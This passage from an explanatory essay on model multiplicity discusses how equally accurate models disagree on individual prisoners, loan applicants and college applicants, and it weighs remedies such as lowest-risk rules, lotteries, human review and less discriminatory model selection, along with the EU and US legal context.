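The way Singh and Castillo built the pool probably raised agreement too. All the models used the same training data, so the 91% doesn't include disagreement that another sample of prisoners might cause. The solver also ran out of time before proving it had found the best models, and the search kept only a few models per seed. Singh and Castillo found similar agreement in smaller pools drawn at random from the 78 models, but such pools would show similar agreement whatever models the search had missed. Because the pool is incomplete, the 30% is only a minimum.

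### Giving each person the lowest risk score

For the disputed cases, Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any model in the pool produces. With two labels, the rule predicts that someone will reoffend only if all 78 models predict it. They base the rule on the criminal-law principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Prisoners usually can't see how a model scored them, let alone find an equally good model that would have scored them lower. The rule gives them the lower score without their having to appeal, and each score still comes from one model that staff can explain.

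The table compares the results for people released in 2019. CatBoost, which an outside audit had recommended as a replacement for RisCanvi, uses many decision trees.

| Model | Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | Reoffenders missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 5% | 84% | 71.5% |
| CatBoost | 47% | 12% | 63.6% |
| Basic scoring model | 43% | 17% | 64.6% |
| Lowest-risk rule | 28% | 31% | 71.2% |

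The rule would wrongly flag about 200 fewer people than the basic scoring model and miss about 77 more reoffenders. It is therefore an improvement if missing a reoffender is less than about 2.6 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. But it would wrongly flag about five times as many people as RisCanvi itself and miss far fewer reoffenders, so it is lenient only compared with the other new models.

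Some of the improvement has causes other than giving people the benefit of the doubt. The pool's models had already been selected for smaller gaps between groups, which the basic model had not. Reoffenders also made up 55% of the people in the training data, compared with 29% in the test data, because for people released between 2015 and 2018 the researchers could include those who had already reoffended, but not those who might still do so within five years. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that this imbalance helps explain why a rule that lowers risk scores did well.

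A single model with a higher threshold might have done about as well as the rule. The average of the two error rates fell only slightly, from 30.0% for the basic model to 29.4% under the rule, so the rule mainly exchanged one kind of error for the other. Singh and Castillo found that the rule had higher balanced accuracy than ensembling, random selection and a highest-risk rule, but they didn't compare it with a single model with a raised threshold.

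The rule also becomes more lenient as the pool grows, because each added model can lower a person's score but never raise it. Suppose 1% of near-best models would rate a particular prisoner as low risk. A pool of 78 models drawn at random has a 54% chance of including at least one such model, so the prisoner's result would still depend on luck. An institution that adopts the rule has to decide in advance which models qualify and how thoroughly to search for them.

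### Matching the rule to the decision

Singh and Castillo recommend their rule for punitive decisions, where an overestimate of risk harms the person assessed. It suits a bank less well, because approving everyone whom any near-best model would approve could leave some borrowers with debts they can't repay. The rule also fails when awards are limited. If the bank has ten grants and 30 applicants make the top ten under at least one model, it can't give grants to all 30.

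For ordinary loans, if the bank's officers can review 500 of every 10,000 applications, it could send them the 500 with the lowest self-consistency and use the majority vote for the rest. The threshold would then depend on how many applications the officers can review, instead of being the 0.75 used in an experiment. The bank can test whether the reviews help by giving officers past applications with the outcomes hidden and comparing their error rate with the majority vote's on the same cases.

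The officers should see how the models split, not just one model's score. Singh and Castillo cite reports of prosecutors in Catalonia opposing a prisoner's release because of a high RisCanvi score, even though staff had already lowered the score and given their reasons. A bank could make the same mistake if it kept one model's refusal on an applicant's file after an officer had approved the loan.

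## Judging when an arbitrary prediction wrongs someone

Whichever rule the bank adopts for disputed cases, it will refuse some applicants whom an equally accurate model would have approved. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, argue that such a refusal is hard to justify. Their argument has four steps:

1. The bank owes an applicant a good reason for a decision this important, including a reason for using the model that made it.
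2. The bank's usual reason is that it chose the most accurate model.
3. Another model is just as accurate and would have approved the applicant.
4. Accuracy therefore gives the bank no reason to use the model that refused the applicant.

Black and colleagues note that, in theory, the third step is true of everyone. A developer could add an exception for one person to any model and barely change its accuracy. If that were enough, no refusal could be justified. The argument is more convincing when it covers only models that a competent team could realistically have deployed. An applicant whom 45% of training runs would approve has a much stronger complaint than one approved only by a model that a solver had to search for.

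The first step is the most disputed. Black and colleagues support it by pointing out that concern about careless lending helped bring about the main US credit laws. But they concede that these laws require a lender only to explain a refusal. The lender has to justify how it makes decisions only if its method puts a protected group, such as a racial minority, at a disadvantage.

Better models won't necessarily solve the problem. Models close to the best possible predictor would have to agree with one another, but real models usually fall far short of that predictor. Developers often gain accuracy by using more flexible models, whose predictions vary more from run to run.

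Black and colleagues propose that the bank write down what an acceptable model must do, and why, before it chooses one. The requirements might include 95% accuracy, the use of recent banking activity only, and similar error rates across groups. Many models may still qualify, and *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) points out that nobody can give a reason for some choices, such as the seed. The bank then needs a reason for how it settles the remaining disagreement. Black and colleagues call a choice arbitrary if nobody thought about it, and random if someone deliberately left it to chance. By that definition, a bank that draws a model by lot for a stated reason isn't acting arbitrarily.

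### Cut-offs and human judgement

One reply is that any cut-off separates people who are almost alike. A bank that approves scores above 0.5 will refuse someone at 0.499 and approve someone at 0.501, and few people would say this wrongs the first applicant. If another model swapped the two, neither would have much reason to complain, because their cases were about equally strong.

This reply works only for near-ties, and some applicants score 0.9 under one model and 0.1 under another. The bank can also give a reason for its cut-off, such as the risk at which a loan stops being profitable, but it has no reason for choosing one random seed over another.

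Another reply is that human decisions vary too. Two loan officers can read the same file differently, so the bank should compare the churn between its models with the disagreement between its officers. If the officers disagree more, replacing them with a model makes each decision less arbitrary. However, it also replaces the varied habits of, say, 200 officers with a single rule applied to every applicant.

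Black and colleagues describe a study of 500,000 files in which 29% of consumers had credit scores that differed by at least 50 points between three US credit bureaus. The legal scholars Citron and Pasquale took this as a sign of arbitrary scoring, but the differences also meant that a consumer with a poor score at one bureau might have a better one at another.

### The same model at every institution

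Creel and Hellman argue that a single arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. A lender with a poor screening tool mainly harms its own interests, and borrowers have no general right to a lender that pursues profit efficiently. The decision might still wrong someone for another reason, such as racial discrimination or a broken promise about the criteria. They argue that arbitrariness becomes a moral problem when the same rule shuts a person out of many opportunities. Someone whom one employer rejects for an odd reason can apply elsewhere, but may not find work anywhere if every employer buys the same software.

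On this view, disagreement between models can protect people. Suppose an applicant tries five lenders. The table shows the chance that at least one approves if the lenders all share one model, and if each picks its own at random from the same set of good models.

| Share of good models that would approve | Five lenders, one shared model | Five lenders, separate models |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 41% |
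| 30% | 30% | 83% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.8% |

The average number of approvals is the same in both columns, but separate models leave far fewer people with none. Separate models may also benefit institutions. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Kleinberg and colleagues showing that companies can end up with worse employees if they all use the same recruiting software.

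Variety can also increase defaults. If the models are calibrated as a pool, 90% of the applicants in the top row would default, and separate models would let four times as many of them borrow. Variety does not help people whom every model refuses. *Allocation Multiplicity* studied how hospitals might allocate healthcare and found that using different good models helped less than supporters of the approach had hoped, partly because every model rated some of the same qualified people as risky.

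Black and colleagues disagree that arbitrariness matters only on a large scale, because US credit laws seem to protect applicants from it even when they could go to another lender. Ganesh and colleagues add that law and medicine often have no second decision-maker. A prisoner can't apply to a competing parole system, so one arbitrary refusal shuts them out completely. Creel and Hellman's own reasoning therefore implies that many arbitrary decisions by courts and public agencies are wrong.

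The best remedy depends on who is deciding. Black and colleagues suggest that a government body, which has a special duty to be consistent, use a majority vote of equally accurate models. For private lenders, they suggest that each one draw its own model at random and keep it. If all lenders used majority votes of similar pools of models, they would refuse the same people.

### Lotteries for scarce goods

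*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) uses the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness to argue for lotteries when an institution can't give everyone what they have a good claim to. If two people have claims to something only one can have, a lottery respects the loser's claim by giving them a chance. If the institution always picks the person with the highest score, someone who just misses out gets no chance, however small the difference in scores. The paper also argues that institutions that always choose the same candidates can't learn how others would have done.

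Suppose the bank has ten grants to award. It could draw one near-best model at random and give the grants to the ten applicants that model ranks highest. An applicant ranked in the top ten by 40% of the models would have a 40% chance of a grant, and the bank would always award exactly ten. If it drew a separate model for each applicant, each applicant's chance would be the same, but the bank might award seven grants or thirteen.

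This argument applies only to scarce goods that people have claims to. It applies less well to ordinary loans, because a bank can usually lend to everyone it expects will repay. It also does not support using a lottery to decide who stays in prison, since nobody has a claim to be punished.

### Choosing a less discriminatory model

If equally accurate models affect groups differently, the bank can choose one that treats them more equally. Black and colleagues describe research by Rodolfa and colleagues that found such models for criminal justice, housing and education.

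Some applicants will lose loans they would have received under the other model. The legal scholar Pauline Kim argues that they have no complaint, because nobody is entitled to a particular model when several are equally accurate. Her point seems to undermine the argument from justification, since a refused applicant isn't entitled to the more favourable model either. Black and colleagues can reply that the applicant is owed a reason for the choice of model rather than a particular model, and that reducing discrimination counts as a reason but an unexamined seed doesn't.

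The bank shouldn't expect to find a less discriminatory model by luck. Singh and Castillo cite evidence that a near-best model picked at random can be much more discriminatory than the least discriminatory one. The search in their prison study covered eight groups, or 28 pairs, but it only had to track the highest and lowest error rates, because the difference between those two is always the largest gap between any pair.

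Removing a protected characteristic from the data is less reliable, because a model can make the same predictions from other features, as Black and colleagues point out. The bank should therefore set a limit on the gap itself.

The bank must also allow for luck when it compares models. Suppose it tests 20 models on 1,000 people from each of two groups, and average churn is 8%. By the earlier formula, the standard deviation due to chance is 0.63 percentage points for each group's error rate and 0.89 points for the gap between the two rates. Even if all 20 models were equally fair, the one with the most favourable gap would look about 1.7 points better than average. The bank should therefore measure the chosen model's gap again on new cases.

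Ali and colleagues propose equalising error rates only among disputed cases, so that fairness adjustments never change a decision on which the good models agree. In their example, two classifiers are both 80% accurate but disagree on 29% of cases. The first classifier's false positive rate is 32 percentage points higher for one group than for the other, while the second's is 25 points lower for that same group. A standard fairness method reduced accuracy to 68%. Using the first classifier for a random 44% of decisions and the second for the rest would reduce the expected gap to zero and keep accuracy at 80%. (Their method balances only the errors on disputed cases.) The groups would be treated more equally, but each disputed decision would depend on a random draw.

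### When fairness corrections make decisions less stable

Standard fairness methods can also unintentionally make individual predictions less stable. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, trained sets of ten models that differed only in their random seeds, then applied several of these methods. On data from Brazil's college entrance exam, the methods reduced the average gap between racial groups in true and false positive rates from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. But with two of the methods, scores varied much more between seeds for half of the students, and less for the other half. When predicting school performance instead, the corrected models agreed on about half of the students, but for 20% the prediction was close to a coin toss.

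Long and colleagues explain how this can happen with a model that has one feature and one cut-off. The most accurate cut-off is 0, but it leaves a gap of 0.15 between groups. If the developer allows a gap of at most 0.1, two other cut-offs tie for best, and people who fall between them get opposite decisions. The earlier point that an extra requirement can't enlarge a set of near-best models assumes a fixed limit on error. Here the limit has to rise because the requirement excludes the most accurate model, and more models can meet the higher limit.

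The size of the effect is uncertain because the main results measure variation in scores rather than in decisions. Long and colleagues found that corrected models tend to give scores near 0 or 1. If two models score an applicant at 0.51 and 0.49 before correction and at 1 and 0 afterwards, the scores are 50 times further apart, but the models disagreed about the decision both before and after.

Not every method had this effect; with one, the corrected models agreed on 90% of the Brazilian students. Averaging also helped. Averages of 30 corrected models on the Brazilian data, and of 17 on the other dataset, varied no more than single uncorrected models. The averages remained fair in these experiments, though Long and colleagues couldn't prove that they always would. *When mitigating bias is unfair* (2023) also reports that the same correction may change a person's outcome in one run and not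 in another. A bank that uses such a method should measure churn before and after the correction.

### A test in college admissions

When people make the final decision, disagreement between models matters only if it changes what they decide. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether it did at a highly selective US university during its 2021–22 admissions cycle.

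Two models predicted an applicant's chance of admission, using the same method and features. One was trained on the previous year's applications and the other on the previous two years'. On one set of past applications, the first model ranked a random admitted applicant above a random rejected one 86.9% of the time, and the second did so 87.8% of the time. Admissions officers saw each prediction as a score from 1 to 10, based on which tenth of applicants it fell into. They used the scores to decide which files to read first or more closely, and no score admitted or rejected anyone automatically.

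For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers chose at random which of two models' scores to show the officers, who didn't know which model it came from. Neither model was known to be worse than the other. The models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants, or 14,305 people, and the average difference across all applicants was 1.5 points. The researchers could therefore compare applicants who happened to get the higher of their two scores with those who got the lower one.

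| Applicants whose scores differed | Admitted when officers saw the lower score | Admitted when officers saw the higher score | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model scored higher (7,166) | 4.20% | 4.48% | 0.29 |
| Second model scored higher (7,139) | 3.71% | 4.27% | 0.56 |
| All (14,305) | about 4.0% | about 4.4% | 0.42 |

The overall difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, so the experiment rules out a large average effect. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, so a 1.1-point increase would raise their chances by about a quarter.

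Lee and colleagues overstate how well their figures support their conclusion that the displayed score made little difference even when the models disagreed substantially. Their breakdown by size of disagreement reverses the signs in the rows where the first model gave the higher score. For example, where that model scored applicants three points higher, officers admitted 5.3% of those shown the higher score and 1.6% of those shown the lower one, a rise of 3.7 percentage points that the paper lists as a fall. The next table corrects the signs and combines both directions.

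| Difference between the two scores | Applicants | Effect of showing the higher score (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,375 | −0.5 | −1.6 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 3,880 | +1.3 | 0.0 to 2.5 |
| 3 | 2,213 | +2.4 | 1.0 to 3.8 |
| 4 | 1,156 | +0.4 | −1.7 to 2.5 |
| 5 | 462 | −4.3 | −7.2 to −1.4 |
| 6 | 164 | +1.2 | −2.9 to 5.3 |

Showing the higher score raised admissions by about 1.1 percentage points, from roughly 3%, among all applicants whose scores differed by two to six points (interval 0.3 to 1.9). This is weaker evidence than a planned test because the decision to exclude one-point differences came after the results were known. The effect also doesn't grow steadily with the size of the difference, and it reverses at five points, probably by chance. Lee and colleagues found almost no average effect among applicants who received a 9 or 10 from at least one model. The experiment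 doesn't settle whether larger disagreements changed some decisions.

Even if the scores had no effect, it would be unclear whether the officers mostly ignored them or used them but discounted small differences. Part of the disagreement between the models also came from real changes between the two years of applicants, not from chance in training.

The result may not hold where scores have more influence on decisions. The officers were experienced, read essays and recommendation letters, and treated the score as a rough guide. Lee and colleagues cite a study of criminal sentencing in Virginia in which higher risk scores did lead to longer sentences. If the bank's model approves or refuses loans automatically, every change in its predictions changes a decision.

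### What people think of the remedies

Meyer and colleagues surveyed 358 US adults about eight uses of AI, including tumour detection, tax audits and airline upgrades. Participants rated how fair a system was, learned that an equally good model would disagree with it in some cases, and rated it again. Average ratings didn't change significantly (p = 0.70). On a seven-point scale, ratings of the system's outcomes fell by 0.12 points, while ratings of whether it was appropriate to use the system rose by 0.13.

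This is weak evidence that people don't mind arbitrary predictions. Participants read an explanation of multiplicity before their first rating, so any drop in their opinion may have come too early for the survey to detect. The researchers also didn't tell any participants that their own results depended on the choice of model, which is the refused applicant's situation.

Participants had much clearer opinions about what to do when two models disagree. They chose between pairs of remedies, some of which came with a small cost. They picked a human expert in 79.5% of the pairs that included one, and a random choice in only 27.9%. They tended to reject keeping the original model's answer but were fairly comfortable with training a more complex model. They preferred a human more strongly when more was at stake.

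These answers conflict with the philosophical case for lotteries but don't refute it. Participants may have assumed that an expert would know the right answer, which isn't always true in disputed cases. When they could suggest their own solutions, some proposed a random choice for airline upgrades, where seats are scarce. For someone the system judges only once, a random choice between two models is no more of a gamble than using whichever model the developer happened to train. Still, the survey suggests that a bank that wants customers to accept its decisions would have to explain why it was using a lottery.

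### What the law requires

As Singh and Castillo explain, the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires developers of systems it classes as high-risk, including tools that assess the risk of reoffending, to make them suitably accurate, robust and resilient to inconsistencies. The Act also classes scoring people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so it would cover the bank's loan model. It requires the system in use to perform consistently, but doesn't expressly require developers to check whether another equally accurate model would have decided differently. Frohnapfel and colleagues propose measuring multiplicity to assess how well a system performs for individuals under the Act.

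Most of the Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, so the bank should check which date is now in force.

US law approaches the issue through rules against discrimination. Black and colleagues explain that, under official guidance on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as it stood in 2022, a lending practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be illegal even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate. The lender could defend the practice as a legitimate business need, but not if a less harmful practice would meet that need equally well. Black and colleagues infer that a lender would take a legal risk by passing over an equally accurate but less discriminatory model.

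Lenders can't assume this still holds. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, and that November the federal consumer finance regulator proposed removing this kind of liability from its lending rules. Employment law has a firmer basis, because Congress wrote a similar test into statute in 1991. But under that test the worker normally has to identify the less discriminatory alternative, which is difficult for someone who can't see the employer's model or train other models.

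Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose shifting that burden. A company whose model had discriminatory effects would have to show that, before using the model, it made a reasonable search for a better one. They would apply this duty to housing, employment and credit, and they also want new regulations to require such searches during development. Their proposal would help groups that a model disadvantages, but it would do little for an applicant whose group does no worse than others and who was refused only because of the random seed used in training.
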